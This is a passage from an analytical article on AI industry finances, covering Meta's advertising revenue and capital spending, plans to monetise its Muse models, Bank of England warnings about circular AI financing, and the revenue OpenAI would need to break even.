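Meta is in a different position because its revenue comes mostly from advertisers, not users. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter. A better model can therefore earn Meta money without users noticing an improvement, such as by choosing advertisements they are more likely to click. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) reports that the number of advertisements shown rose by 10% and the average price by 14%. Meta credits AI with helping its advertising business, but other factors also affect those figures.

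Meta has also begun using Muse models to analyse what people post. In tests outside its live services, the models did this better than the older systems and cost over 80% less per item. Meta did not say whether it had saved money in practice.

Meta's spending has grown much faster than its revenue. Its capital spending, mostly on servers, data centres and networks, was $72.2 billion in 2025. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, after raising the lower end of its forecast by $5 billion in October, and has given no range for 2027. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, put third-quarter capital spending at $34.9 billion, up $15.5 billion from a year earlier. Over the same year, free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by a smaller amount, $12.7 billion, to minus $2.1 billion.

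Gerut adds that Meta will move money from Reality Labs to AI. Bosworth's own division is thus helping to finance the build-out he defended.

When Meta (2026) published these results, Zuckerberg said, "Our investments are paying off." Operating profit had fallen by 37%, but only because of a $10 billion legal settlement over young people's safety. Without it, profit would have risen from $20.5 billion to $22.9 billion. The investor Michael Burry had predicted in January that Meta's return on its invested capital would crash. Goldman (2026) explained the worry behind this in *Why Meta is positioning itself as an AI infrastructure giant*: Meta used to make huge profits without spending vast sums on buildings and machines, and it was giving up that advantage. One quarter can't settle the argument, because Meta deducts the cost of a data centre from its reported profit gradually, over the years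 the centre is in use.

Muse is Meta's main attempt to earn money from consumers in a new way. Its free version includes about 100 million tokens a week, and heavier users can subscribe on an iPhone for $20 or $100 a month, according to 钛媒体's *Meta已经想清楚Muse靠什么赚钱* (2026). Meta expects most people to stay on the free version and plans to charge the seller when Muse helps complete a purchase.

Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta's apps earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American user and that he expected Muse to earn more, Osmonbekov reports. If Meta's fee were 3%, each user would have to buy $10,000 worth of goods and travel through Muse a year for Meta to earn $300. That is about 50 purchases at the current average of about $200. If all 10 million people who had set up Muse spent that much, Meta would collect $3 billion a year, about 2% of its capital spending for 2026.

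Meta would need many more users, a higher fee or both. It also needs sellers to cooperate, and is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that lets a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects adoption to be uneven because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers. By late October Meta had not reported revenue or profit for Muse separately.

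### Borrowed money and a small effect on output

Bosworth described the boom as private capital building things that will be useful to the public. If companies funded it entirely from profits, their shareholders would bear most of the losses from a mistake. But the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026).

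The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on its chips. The chipmaker's sales look like independent demand, although it partly funded them. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. The Bank warned that such links make trouble in one place more likely to spread, and that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. Pension savers and borrowers with no stake in any AI company could therefore also be hurt. Ramaswamy had similarly predicted in Davos that a correction would bring down the entire stock market, including his own company.

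The benefits to the wider economy are still modest. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large boom because most of the money is spent on imports, which add to other countries' output. The gain is about 0.6% when it includes extra spending by households that feel richer because share prices have risen, so roughly half of it would be at risk if share prices fell. Furman called the signs that AI has made workers more productive "debatable and not large".

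His estimate doesn't refute Bosworth, who was talking about the long run. The tenfold growth in grain shipments came 27 years after the Erie Canal opened, and an economist might have found little growth in the canal's third year. But a company has to repay its bondholders on fixed dates, and it can go bankrupt even if its data centres would eventually have been worth building.

### If businesses pay more and consumers do not

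OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter. If models keep improving at specialised work but consumer revenue stays at $5 billion a quarter, business revenue would have to rise from $5 billion to $15.9 billion a quarter for the company to break even, assuming existing costs don't change and the extra customers cost nothing to serve. If half of each additional dollar went on computing power, business revenue would have to reach $26.8 billion, more than five times the current figure.

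OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter, and at that pace the company would get there in two to three quarters. But that pace may already have ended. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

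Breaking even would still not repay the money already spent. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whose forecasts Gerut quotes, expects capital spending on technology infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026, almost double the 2025 figure, and $1.2 trillion in 2027. The yearly profit needed to repay an investment I over n years with a return of r is

yearly profit = I × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

If investors want a 10% annual return and the equipment lasts five years, the 2026 spending alone must earn about $208 billion a year after running costs. If the equipment lasts ten years, that falls to about $129 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate, before costs. They don't have to earn the full amount, since much of the equipment serves advertising, search and ordinary cloud computing. But consumer subscriptions are far too small to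 make up a shortfall, so most of the money would have to come from businesses and advertisers.

Business customers may well provide the revenue to justify the investment, though perhaps not soon enough. Anthropic's growth shows how quickly companies will spend on a model that does useful work. But Abhijit Dubey, chief executive of the technology services company NTT Data, told Axios in January that companies were adopting AI more slowly than the industry was building data centres. He expected any correction to be short.

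In this scenario, companies that sell to businesses could recover their investment while those that rely on consumer subscriptions struggle. Meta could do well if AI keeps raising the value of its advertising. Bosworth's claim about society could hold even if many investors lost money, because customers would still benefit from lower prices.

But everyday users might see even less of the progress, because a company that can't earn more from them has little reason to give them its most expensive model.
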